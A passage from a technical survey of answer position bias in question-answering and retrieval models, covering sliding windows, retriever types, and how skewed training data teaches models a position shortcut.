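Even with comparable scores, a long document is harder, because each window without the answer can produce a wrong span that outscores the right one. Suppose that each such window has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With five windows, the right answer scores highest in $0.98^4$, or 92%, of cases. With 30 windows, the figure is $0.98^{29}$, or 56%. Neighboring windows share text, so their errors aren't really independent, but more windows still make a wrong answer more likely.

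Tasks that keep the output of every window don't have this problem. *Named Entity Recognition using Sliding Window Approach* (2026) labels names of people, places and organizations in Marathi text. The researchers made test documents up to ten times as long by repeating sentences or joining unrelated ones, and F1 stayed between 0.879 and 0.890 across all lengths and window sizes. Labeling names takes little context and, unlike question answering, doesn't require choosing the right window and rejecting the rest.

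*RoR* (Read-over-Read; Zhao, Bao and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of competing answers by reading twice. A first model takes up to five candidate answers from each window. The program merges overlapping candidates and joins them into one short text, always under 512 tokens. For TriviaQA, where a bare name would give little information, it uses the sentences around the candidates. A second model then reads this text in one pass, so all the candidates share one softmax.

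The last step is a vote among the candidates from both readings. Each candidate's vote is its average F1 overlap with the others, and its final score gives equal weight to this overlap and the model's own score. The vote doesn't depend on how high any window's scores are, so it partly avoids the problem of comparing scores across windows.

| Model | TriviaQA F1, one reading | TriviaQA F1, with RoR |
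|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| ELECTRA | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| Longformer | 77.8 | 80.0 |

On QuAC, ELECTRA's score rose from 73.8% to 75.7%. The second reading contributed 0.7 points of the gain and the vote 0.6. The rest came from re-ranking the candidates within each window and from training on other datasets. The second model reads only the candidates, so it can't recover an answer that the first model missed.

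### What windows do to late answers

An answer at tokens 2,940 to 2,946 lies exactly 20 strides after the one at tokens 380 to 386. As with the earlier answer, two windows contain all of it and two cut through it, with the same amounts of text on each side. The edge effect therefore depends on the answer's position in the window, not in the document. BERT also restarts its position numbering in each window, so a late answer doesn't land in positions that got little training.

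The extra competition in a long document hurts early answers as much as late ones, so it is an effect of length, not position. The effect of length can be large. In Gong and colleagues' results, the ordinary BERT reader scored 81.8% F1 on CoQA documents of 300 to 400 tokens and 67.2% on longer ones, though only 2.5% of the questions were about the longer documents. Gong and colleagues didn't break the scores down by answer position.

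Systems do miss late answers when they stop reading early, and many limit the number of windows to save time. Zhao and colleagues read at most 15 windows per question on TriviaQA, where by their count the input averages about 11,000 tokens. With windows of 512 tokens and a stride of 128, the first 15 windows cover about 2,300 tokens, a fifth of the average input. The system never reads the rest, just as with truncation. Longformer's windows hold up to 4,096 tokens, so the same 15 windows would reach more than twice as far, which may be one reason for its higher score.

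Gong and colleagues' model has a similar limit. It reads two 512-token windows per document, and its longest step on QuAC is 256 tokens, so it can't read much past token 750. The longest QuAC documents have more than 2,000 tokens. The full method scored 63.6% on documents of 450 to 600 tokens and 43.2% on longer ones, and the limit probably explains part of that difference. During training on TriviaQA, the model read three windows with steps of up to 1,024 tokens, so no window could start after token 2,048.

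The choice of training windows can also put late answers at a disadvantage. In the open-source language library AllenNLP, the *transformer squad* data reader keeps only windows that contain the correct answer for training, but keeps all windows for testing. If most labeled answers are near the top, as in TriviaQA, most training windows come from the openings of articles. The model then has to judge text from the middle and end of a document that looks unlike the text it was trained on, and it has had no training in rejecting windows.

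Overlap partly offsets this skew. With 384-token windows and a stride of 128, an answer in the first 128 tokens of a long document appears in one window, while an answer after token 256 usually appears in three, at a different position in each. If a training set has equal numbers of these early and late answers, about 75% of the windows that contain an answer will contain a late one.

The same repetition can affect the result when the system combines its predictions. Wang and colleagues' baseline adds the scores of identical answers from different passages. With overlapping windows, this would favor answers in the middle of a document, which appear in three windows, over those at either end, which may appear in only one. Pan and colleagues tried several ways of combining repeated answers in an ensemble of four models. Taking the highest score worked best for short answers, at 59.7% F1, while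 the three methods that gave credit for repetition scored between 57.3% and 58.3%.

A model that reads one window at a time normally has no direct way to tell how far into the document it is. Alberti and colleagues gave theirs this information by inserting special tokens that number the paragraphs, lists and tables on each page, because the first few are much more likely to contain the answer. This should help on Wikipedia pages, but it also lets the model learn to score answers in late text lower.

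## Choosing passages before reading them

Reading every window of one long document takes a few dozen passes through the model. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, and running a reader over all of them for each question would take too long. Systems that answer questions from a large collection therefore work in two stages. A fast *retriever* scores every passage and keeps the best few, often 10 to 100, and the reader looks for the answer only in those. Many systems add a slower *reranker* that reorders the retriever's list before the reader sees it. The same arrangement works inside a single long document, as in Geva and Berant's word-overlap search over TriviaQA articles.

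Choosing passages can lose answers in the same way as truncation. If only one passage contains the answer, the system's accuracy is again a product, $R_k A_{\text{read}}$, where $R_k$ is the share of questions whose answer passage is among the $k$ passages that reach the reader, and $A_{\text{read}}$ is the reader's accuracy on those questions.

$$A = R_k \, A_{\text{read}}$$

Suppose the retriever finds the right passage for 90% of questions with early answers and 75% of those with late ones, and the reader, when given the right passage, is correct 80% of the time in both cases. The system then scores 72% on early answers and 60% on late ones, although its reader has no position gap. Raising the reader's accuracy to 90% would widen the system's gap from 12 points to 13.5.

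### Four ways to score a passage

BM25 counts words. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$, the score is

$$\sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\,\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

where $f_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the passage, $\text{idf}(t)$ is higher for rarer words, $|p|$ is the passage's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. Word positions don't appear in the formula, so shuffling the passage leaves its score unchanged. BM25 can still do a little worse on late answers, because only long passages contain them and the formula marks long passages down.

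An *embedding model* turns the question and each passage into separate vectors, and a passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the question's. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, so a search takes only milliseconds. Each vector is the model's output at a marker token at the start of the text, its output at the last token, or the average of its outputs at all the tokens.

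ColBERT and similar models keep a vector for every token. For each question token $i$, they find the passage token $j$ with the most similar vector, and add up these best matches:

$$\sum_i \max_j \; \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}_j$$

Nello's Italian search model works this way.

A reranker reads the question and the passage together as one sequence, as a BERT reader does, and returns a single relevance score. It can compare every word of the question with every word of the passage, but it can't compute anything before the question arrives. Hofstätter and colleagues put the added delay at seconds per query, so systems run rerankers only on a short list of passages.

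### What happens in a single vector

One vector has to represent the whole passage. Suppose a passage has four parts, and its vector is a weighted average of the four part vectors. The question has a similarity of 0.8 to the part with the answer and 0.1 to each of the others. A competing passage on the same topic, without the answer, has a similarity of 0.26 to the question.

| Weights of the four parts | Answer in the first part | Answer in the last part |
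|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.25 each) | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Opening favored (0.4, then 0.2 each) | 0.38 | 0.24 |

With equal weights, the right passage beats its competitor wherever the answer is. With more weight on the opening, it wins if the answer comes first and loses if the answer comes last. Length also lowers the score. If the right passage had eight equally weighted parts, it would score 0.19 and lose whether the answer came first or last.

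A scorer with one vector per token doesn't have to average them, but position can still affect its scores because the network that produces the vectors takes each token's position as input. Hofstätter and colleagues measured this effect in a small ranking model called TK. They compared the vectors of the same word at different positions in different passages and recorded how much the similarity fell as the distance between positions grew. The average fall was 0.176 for a model trained on MS MARCO, where answers tend to come early, and 0.056 for one trained on SQuAD.

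### The same questions for every kind of scorer

*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* compared all four kinds of scorer on two test sets. In the first, the task is to find the paragraph that answers each of the 92,749 answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The study sorted these questions into six bins by the character position where the answer starts, from 0 to 100 in the first bin to 500 to 3,120 in the last.

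SQuAD paragraphs are short, so the second test set comes from FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. Language models wrote the questions, each aimed at the beginning, middle or end of a page.

Embedding models and ColBERT-style models did worse when the relevant text came later, with an average drop of 15.6%. BM25 and the rerankers were less affected. They were tested on the same questions, so if the drop were due only to harder questions about later text, they should have dropped as much.

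Zeng and colleagues removed most of the remaining doubt about length with PosIR, a benchmark that compares positions only among documents of similar length. They tested ten embedding models in ten languages. The table gives the Position Sensitivity Index, which is higher when position matters more.

| Model | Up to 512 tokens | Up to 1,024 | Up to 1,536 | Up to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
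| bge-m3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Answer position has little effect on most models in short documents, but it strongly affects some of them in long ones. Most models favored the start of the document, but NV-Embed-v2, the model most sensitive to position, favored the end.

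To see where the two tendencies come from, Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly each token affected the relevance score in 3,131 pairs, each made up of a question and a long document with the answer near the middle. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which favors openings, the effect peaked at the first tokens and then fell sharply. In NV-Embed-v2, the effect was low for the first fifth of the document and rose from the midpoint to the end. They point out that this is a correlation.

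A model that represents a text as a single vector has to weight the parts of the text somehow, and training probably affects those weights more than the way the model builds the vector. Across the ten models, Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between position sensitivity and model size, vector size, attention type or token-pooling method. Yu and colleagues trained one model, ModernBERT, with four pooling methods. The method affected the retriever's accuracy, but the retriever still favored the part of the document that the training questions were about.

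### Rerankers trained on early answers

Rerankers aren't inherently robust to answer position either. Hofstätter and colleagues used two BERT models, a reranker and a model that represents each passage as one vector, to reorder MS MARCO passages that BM25 had retrieved. The passages are only a few sentences long, so truncation doesn't affect the results.

Their correction is the same random cut and swap that exposed the bias in models trained on MS MARCO. If a passage has $n$ words and the cut falls at word $r$, the new passage is

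$$\tilde{p} = [\,p_r, \dots, p_n, \; p_1, \dots, p_{r-1}\,]$$

Cutting a ten-word passage before word 7 and swapping the two parts moves an answer at word 2 to sixth place. The relevance labels apply to whole passages, so they remain valid and need no new annotation. Hofstätter and colleagues also tried cutting between sentences, but too many web passages had no punctuation, and the answers didn't spread out evenly.

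They used the swap on the training passages, on the test passages, or on both. The table gives nDCG@10.

| Model and training passages | Original test passages | Swapped test passages |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker, original | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| Reranker, swapped | 0.416 | 0.415 |
| One vector, original | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| One vector, swapped | 0.362 | 0.364 |

After ordinary training, the reranker lost 8.6% of its score when the answers moved, and the one-vector model lost 11.8%. After training on swapped passages, each model did equally well on both test sets.

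The swap leaves a broken sentence in the middle of the passage, but this probably did not cause the losses. A reranker trained on the original SQuAD paragraphs fell only from 0.908 to 0.902 when the test paragraphs were cut in the same way.

Swapped training lowered performance by 3% to 4% on the original test set, where a preference for openings helps. Whether that drop is a problem depends on where the answers lie in the texts that people will search. Hofstätter and colleagues think that an answer's position shouldn't matter within a passage of a few sentences. The swap also made word vectors less dependent on position, reducing TK's average fall in similarity from 0.176 to 0.021.

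They then trained models on MS MARCO before SQuAD, a common approach when data are scarce. The one-vector model scored 0.792 on SQuAD with swapped MS MARCO passages, 0.788 with the original passages, and 0.780 with no MS MARCO training. The reranker did not improve with the swapped passages.

The 2025 study tested newer rerankers, so the two findings are compatible. A reranker processes the question and the whole passage together, so it can find a late match, but it can also learn from skewed data to score late matches too low.

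### Rankers that read long documents

On standard collections, the long-document rankers that Boytsov and colleagues tested did little better than versions that read only the start of each document, and the choice of base model mattered about as much as the extra text. On MS MARCO documents, a BERT ranker limited to 512 tokens had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.394. The best method for reading past that limit with BERT raised this to 0.416, or 0.419 with a larger combining network. Replacing BERT with ELECTRA, a similar model with better pretraining, gave 0.417 with no extra text.

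On their own collection, where no relevant passage starts before token 512, the truncated rankers failed. But the rankers that read further also differed widely in performance, both before and after further training on 50,000 of the collection's queries. Before reranking, the search engine's order had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.207.

| How the ranker reads the document | MS MARCO training only | After further training |
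|---|---|---|
| In chunks, keeping the best chunk's score | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| In chunks, averaging the scores | 0.154 | 0.365 |
| In chunks, combined by a small Transformer | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| In one pass (MOSAIC) | 0.120 | 0.397 |

Any score below 0.207 means that the reranker made the order of the list worse. MOSAIC, Big-Bird (0.126), TinyLLAMA (0.078) and JINA (0.069), which all read the document in one pass, scored below this level. Longformer was the exception. Keeping the best chunk's score worked better without further training, probably because the ranker scores each chunk separately and a chunk's place in the document has little influence on its score.

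After further training, the models that can learn from the whole document overtook the simple rule. But relevant passages come late in both the new training data and the new test data, so some of the improvement may come from learning to favor later text. This test can't separate that effect from improvement due to learning to read every position equally well.

The collection is also artificial, since each document joins unrelated passages. It shows that a ranker can fail on late text, but real documents with late answers may be easier or harder.

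Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, extended the comparison to RankGPT, a method that prompts a commercial language model to rank the candidates. On the collection with late passages, RankGPT and many of the models that accept long input did no better than a random order. The researchers suggest that the models had overfitted to early passages, but this explains less about RankGPT, which works from a prompt and needs no training on MS MARCO. They also tried removing the skew from the training data, with limited success, so the swap that worked well on short passages may not work as well on long documents.

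### Benchmarks that reward the bias

The early skew isn't limited to MS MARCO. Boytsov and colleagues found it in four collections of long documents and in six collections from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks that researchers usually treat as short-document tests.

Yu and colleagues measured how this affects a comparison between retrievers. They trained copies of eight models on questions about the beginnings of Wikipedia articles, and other copies on an even mix of questions about beginnings, middles and ends. They tested both sets on three BEIR collections and averaged nDCG@10 over the eight models.

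| BEIR collection | Where the evidence lies | Trained on beginnings | Trained on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Mostly early | 0.491 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | Mostly early | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | More spread out | 0.351 | 0.393 |
| Average | | 0.393 | 0.345 |

A developer who picked a retriever by its average score would choose the one trained only on beginnings. That choice works if users' documents resemble FEVER's, but not if they resemble SciFact's.

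### Long documents in several languages

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, studied the case where a system stores one vector for a page of several unrelated articles, as can happen with old newspapers. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens into one document, in every possible order, so that each article appeared in every position, as in a relocation test. They then computed the cosine similarity between each article's own vector and the vector of the whole document.

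The table shows the results for documents of three articles in one language.

| Language | mGTE: first article | mGTE: second | mGTE: third | jina-v3: first article | jina-v3: second | jina-v3: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Hindi | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

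In mGTE, the vector of a German document is nearly the same as the vector of its first article. In English documents, an article's position changes its influence on the vector much less, so a study of English text alone would underestimate how much position affects this model.

In mixed-language documents, the preference for English partly offsets the preference for openings. When a German article comes first and two English ones follow, their cosine similarities in mGTE are 0.72, 0.69 and 0.66. A German article scores much lower when it comes late. However, cosine similarity is only a relative measure of how much of an article the vector retains, and the study didn't test whether searches failed.

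The vector in mGTE comes from the marker token at the start of the text, and Schuhmacher and colleagues found that this token gives more attention to the first 128 tokens than to any later block of that size. The attention pattern matched the similarities in only some of their tests, so it explains only part of the bias. Their remedy needs no training. In the upper half of the network's layers, it gives every 128-token block the same total attention from the marker token and keeps the proportions within each block. This lowered the similarity for the first article and raised it for the later ones. In some mixed documents the correction went too far, and late English articles were better represented than a first article in another language.

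*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested the remedy on actual searches and made its strength adjustable. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends the original attention with the equalized version. If the first of eight blocks originally receives 40% of the attention, full equalization gives it 12.5%, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it about 26%. Stronger settings found more late passages but lost more early ones, and the best compromise was $\lambda = 0.5$ in half of the layers. On PosIR, this setting lowered position sensitivity at every document length for both models that take their vector from a starting marker token, and it largely preserved or improved their overall accuracy. The other eight models that Zeng and colleagues tested on PosIR take their vector from the last token or an average.

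## Position as a shortcut learned from skewed training data

If nearly all of a model's training answers were near the start of the paragraph, it can miss an answer near the end even when the whole paragraph is in its input. It has learned a *position shortcut*, a tendency to predict the places where training answers were common, whatever the text there says. Ko and colleagues ran the main experiments on this, using training sets they deliberately skewed.

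### Why predicting positions invites the shortcut

An extractive model learns to predict the answer's start and end positions, so it can lower its training loss just by learning which positions are common. For example, a paragraph might have five sentences of 24 tokens each. A model that ignores both the question and the text, and spreads its probability evenly over all 120 tokens, has a start-position loss of ln 120, or 4.79. If every training answer starts in the first sentence, the model can instead spread its probability evenly over just the first 24 tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 24, or 3.18.

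The lowest loss that such a model can reach is the entropy of the *answer prior*, which is the share $b_i$ of training answers that start at each position $i$:

$$H = -\sum_i b_i \ln b_i$$

A model gains less from learning answer position when answers are spread more evenly across positions. For SQuAD's distribution of answer sentences, assuming five sentences of equal length per paragraph, the gain is only about 0.06.

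A real reader also uses the text, and the position habit gets mixed in with its reading. The slope of the start loss with respect to token $i$'s score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = P_i - y_i$$

where $P_i$ is the model's probability for that token and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer starts there and 0 otherwise. Training lowers a score when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. If all the training answers are in the first sentence, $y_i$ is 0 for every later token in every example, so each step pushes the later tokens' scores down and no step ever pushes one up. A model that can adjust its scores by position alone will keep doing so until its average probability at each position matches the answer prior there. BERT has an obvious way to do this, because each input slot has its own vector.

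### Training only on first-sentence answers

Ko and colleagues trained BiDAF, BERT and XLNet on the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence. They kept the paragraphs whole and tested the models on SQuAD's ordinary development set. To separate the effect of the skew from that of having less data, they also trained each model on a random sample of the same size. The table gives F1 scores.

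| Training questions | Test questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | All | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample | All | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| First-sentence answers only | All | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| First-sentence answers only | Answer in first sentence | 72.91 | 85.81 | 87.24 |
| First-sentence answers only | Answer in a later sentence | 4.34 | 12.12 | 16.77 |

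Dropping two thirds of the training data lowered BERT's score by 3.6 points, and the skew lowered it by another 47.6. The skewed model still does well on questions answered in the first sentence, and its overall score of 37.48 comes mostly from those questions, which make up 34% of the development set.

XLNet, which uses relative position encodings, lost the least, but still lost 43 points compared with its random-sample score. BiDAF has no position vectors and did worst on later answers, so position vectors can't be the only source of this shortcut. Its recurrent network's state can carry information about how far it has read.

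*Single-Sentence Reader* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2023) repeated the experiment with six models. Besides BERT, they used RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained longer and on more text, and SpanBERT, whose pretraining focuses on spans. Using a sentence splitter, they found 27,929 first-sentence questions and drew a random sample of the same size. The figures are again F1 scores.

| Model | Skewed training: first-sentence answers | Skewed training: later answers | Random sample: first-sentence answers | Random sample: later answers |
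|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.3 | 17.5 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| BERT-large | 90.9 | 17.5 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.6 | 34.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.8 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| SpanBERT-base | 90.3 | 26.0 | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| SpanBERT-large | 92.6 | 20.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Average | 91.1 | 22.9 | 90.3 | 89.8 |

The larger version of each model did no better on later answers than the smaller one, and the larger RoBERTa and SpanBERT did worse. Every model trained on the skewed data also scored slightly higher on first-sentence answers than the same model trained on the random sample. A developer whose test set had the same skew as the training set would therefore pick the model trained on the skewed data.

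### Cutting and shuffling the training passages

Ko and colleagues identified the cause of the damage with two controls. In one, they deleted everything after the first sentence from the skewed training passages. In the other, they kept all the sentences but shuffled them, so the answer sentence could appear anywhere. They did not change the test passages.

| Training passages (all answers from the first sentence) | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
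|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Cut to the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| Sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |
| Random sample of SQuAD, for comparison | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |

The version of BERT trained on cut passages never saw a token beyond the first sentence during training, yet it scored 81.18 on whole paragraphs. A lack of practice at later positions therefore does little harm on SQuAD. The harm comes from training on later tokens that are always wrong, as the slope of the loss predicts. Ko and colleagues argue that the bias depends on where answers lie relative to the length of the input, and that answers are not skewed within a one-sentence passage.

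The shuffled passages also rule out the explanation that questions about opening sentences are of a special kind and teach a model nothing about the rest, because the questions, answers and sentences are the same as in the skewed set and only the order differs. SQuAD questions rarely depend on sentence order, so shuffling does little harm by making the text incoherent. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, cite an earlier finding that shuffling lowers BERT-large's SQuAD score by only about 1.2%.

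Ko and colleagues don't consider either control a solution. Word-level skew could remain under both, and a model can't learn to combine sentences from a passage that is shuffled or missing most of its text.

### Other sentences and other datasets

Models can also learn this shortcut for positions after the opening. Ko and colleagues built similar training sets from questions whose answers lie in the second, third, fourth, or fifth and later sentences, and tested the resulting models on the whole development set.

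| Training answers in sentence | Training questions | BiDAF F1 | BERT F1 | XLNet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,263 | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| 2 | 20,593 | 25.74 | 43.14 | 55.01 |
| 3 | 15,567 | 19.04 | 52.89 | 54.56 |
| 4 | 10,379 | 16.50 | 58.01 | 58.74 |
| 5 or later | 12,610 | 19.65 | 66.69 | 66.67 |

BERT and XLNet did better the later the answers appeared in their training paragraphs, even though they had less training data. Ko and colleagues attribute this to blurred sentence boundaries. The first sentence always starts at the first token, but the fourth may start at token 50 in one paragraph and token 110 in another, so the training answers spread over many positions and the answer prior is flatter. BiDAF scored below 28 throughout. It also lost the most when trained on the smaller random sample, so part of its decline is probably due to the shrinking training sets.

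BERT did well when test answers were in the same sentence position as the training answers and much worse when they were elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues trained models on the front or back half of SQuAD and NewsQA, a much milder skew, and each model also did worse on answers from the other half.

Ko and colleagues also ran BERT on NewsQA, with articles cut to under 300 words, and on Natural Questions. For each dataset, they trained it either on questions answered in the first sentence or on questions answered later. Each training set had 17,000 questions for NewsQA and 40,000 for Natural Questions.

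| Dataset | Trained on all questions | First-sentence answers only | Later answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 69.94 | 27.99 | 56.15 |
| Natural Questions | 78.79 | 56.79 | 49.59 |

In NewsQA, training on first-sentence answers did far more damage than training on later ones. In Natural Questions, training on later answers did more damage, which would make sense if many of its test answers are in the opening sentence, but the scores aren't broken down by position. There is no random sample of equal size here either, so some of each drop comes from having less data, though that can't account for a fall from 69.94 to 27.99.

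### What changes inside the network

BERT-base represents each word as a vector, and each of its 12 layers replaces that vector with one that includes more of the context. Ko and colleagues measured how much of the original word remains at each layer by taking the cosine similarity between the word's input vector and its vector at that layer. They averaged this over the development passages for each word position and called the result word information. They compared BERT before any question-answering training, after training on all of SQuAD, and after training on examples with answers in the first sentence.

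At the last layer, the skewed model kept more word information at the front of the passage than the model trained on all of SQuAD, and the amount dropped after the first few tokens. The rank correlation between words' start scores and their word information was also much higher in the skewed model, especially in the last few layers. The paper concludes that the skewed model's predictions rely heavily on the first few words.

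This correlation is weak evidence of a cause. A model with a position shortcut gives lower start scores to later positions. If word information also falls with position, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. When Ko and colleagues added a training term that kept word information even across positions, F1 rose only from 37.48 to 39.96, which suggests that the unevenness is more a symptom of the shortcut than its cause.

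Glater and Santos (2023), in *On Answer Position Bias in Transformers for Question Answering*, analyzed five Transformers with different architectures and position encodings. They found that the models tend to store the position bias in their attention matrices, which hold the weight that each token gives to every other token when the network updates its vector. The resulting vectors tie the answer to its usual place in the training data, so the model generalizes poorly to answers elsewhere. If the bias sits in the attention weights, it doesn't depend on one particular position vector, which fits with XLNet's failure in the experiments by Ko and colleagues.

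Attention can also favor some positions without any skew in the data. Models that generate text use a *causal mask*, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that this mask favors early tokens more and more as layers are added. Suppose three tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can see. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each. After two layers, it draws 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the second token's vector already draws half its content from the first. With enough layers, the first token's share approaches 100%. Relative position encodings, such as rotary encodings, partly offset this effect because they favor nearby tokens.

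BERT has no causal mask, so a mask can't explain its position shortcut, and the shortcut disappeared when BERT was trained on a random sample of SQuAD. In a text-generating model, a position gap could come from the mask, the training data or both.

### No gap on ordinary SQuAD

Ko and colleagues found that BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.68 on questions with first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the rest. SQuAD's own lean toward first sentences is therefore too weak to cause a measurable loss, which limits what the skewed experiments can show. Tran and Kretchmar trained on random samples a third of the size and got average scores of 90.3 and 89.8 on the same two groups.

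In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of answers outside the first sentence from 0% to 100%. At 0%, the gap between scores on first-sentence answers and later answers was very large. The two scores met at about 70%, and above that the score on first-sentence answers fell. Ko and colleagues found that 68% of SQuAD's training answers lie outside the first sentence, which is very close to the share at which the scores met.

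Shinoda and colleagues also asked whether models prefer this shortcut to others. They compared it with two:

- word matching, where the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question;
- type matching, where the text has only one name, date or other entity of the kind that the question asks for.

Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that could be solved by any of three shortcuts, one of which was answer position, and then tested them on questions that only one shortcut could solve. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models scored highest where only the position shortcut worked, and that score rose sharply in the first few hundred training steps. The models also scored higher on questions that only one of the other two shortcuts could solve than on questions that none could, so they had learned a mixture of all three.

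They measured how easily a model learns each shortcut by description length. The model trains on a small portion of the data and predicts the answers in the next portion, then adds that portion to its training data and repeats the process. The description length is the total number of bits needed to encode the correct answers using these predictions, and it is lower if the model learns to predict them early. For BERT on Natural Questions, it was 6.28 kilobits when the position shortcut worked, 12.24 when word matching worked and 11.76 when type matching worked. On SQuAD the differences were smaller (4.65, 4.94 and 5.75, in the same order), and for RoBERTa on SQuAD, word matching was easier to learn than position.

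Lai and colleagues found that models similarly learn to match words and types before they learn to recognize paraphrases. BERT reached 90% F1 after 250 steps on training questions it could answer by type matching, and after 350 steps on those that required recognizing a paraphrase. They argue that a model that fits the easy questions early has less to learn from later. The same may happen with position, but they shuffled or filtered the sentences in their passages and didn't study where the answers were.

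### Distance from the question's words

A model can also learn a shortcut based on the answer's *relative position* rather than how far into the document the answer is. Relative position is the distance from the answer span to the nearest word that also occurs in the question. In one SQuAD example, the question asks in what year Notre Dame first granted doctorate degrees, and the text has "in 1924". The word "in" occurs in the question and comes just before the answer, so the relative position is −1.

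Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, define it as follows. If the answer runs from word $s$ to word $e$, a shared word at position $j$ has the distance

$$f(j,s,e) = \begin{cases} j - s & \text{if } j < s \\ 0 & \text{if } s \le j \le e \\ j - e & \text{if } j > e \end{cases}$$

and the relative position $d$ is the distance with the smallest absolute value. Words such as "in" and "the" count. In SQuAD, most values of $d$ are close to zero.

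They trained BERT on SQuAD questions from one range of $d$ at a time, using between 21,266 and 33,256 questions each time, and tested it on every range. The table shows F1, with one column for each value or range of $d$ in the test questions. Italics mark ranges absent from training.

| Training questions | −3 or lower | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 92.5 | 90.1 | 81.4 |
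| $d \le -1$ | 78.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 | *67.8* | *71.6* | *77.2* | *69.5* |
| $d = -1$ or $1$ | *65.6* | *77.7* | 88.7 | *70.0* | 90.9 | *80.8* | *66.4* |
| $d = 0$ | *60.8* | *67.9* | *73.1* | 82.9 | *67.7* | *64.7* | *52.9* |
| $d \ge 1$ | *68.0* | *74.6* | *74.1* | *63.2* | 90.3 | 89.4 | 75.4 |

A model trained only on answers that came after a shared word lost 12 to 21 points when the answer contained a shared word or came before one. Losses of 10 to 20 points are typical in the table, and the model trained on $d = 0$ lost up to 29. There is no random training sample of equal size for comparison, so a few points of each loss come from the smaller training sets. The losses on ranges that were in the training data, mostly 1 to 6 points, give a rough estimate of this effect.

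Even the model trained on all questions scored 8 to 10 points lower when the nearest shared word was three or more words away. Such questions are rare in the training set, but they may also be harder.

If a paragraph moves from the top of a document to the bottom, each answer in it keeps its value of $d$, so relying on relative position doesn't by itself create an accuracy gap between early and late answers. It could contribute to one indirectly, because late paragraphs often use "he" or "the company" for a name that the question spells out, and the nearest shared word may then be further from the answer. Shinoda and colleagues didn't test this.

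### From short paragraphs to long documents

Ko and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only single paragraphs. SQuAD's paragraphs are short, and no ordinary training set has all its answers in the same sentence position. The experiments show that a model will learn to rely on position if the training data allow it, but the size of the performance drop applies only to such extreme skew.

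Answers in long-document datasets are more skewed toward the start than in SQuAD. In TriviaQA, 60% of first occurrences of the answer are in the article's preface. Suppose that the preface is 5% of the text and that answers are spread evenly within the preface and within the rest. A model that reads whole articles could then lower its start loss by about 1.1 from this skew alone, compared with 0.06 for SQuAD's mix and 1.61 when all answers are in the first of five sentences. The incentive to rely on position is therefore large. Geva and Berant's navigation agent learned to stop near the top of articles, and a similar incentive seems to have been the cause.

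Few extractive models read whole articles at once, and sliding windows can weaken the skew because the position numbering restarts in each window. Tao and colleagues add that more than 30% of NewsQA articles have at least 1,000 words, so most of the windows made from them are full and every position vector gets trained. Truncation strengthens the skew because it confines every training answer to the top of the document.

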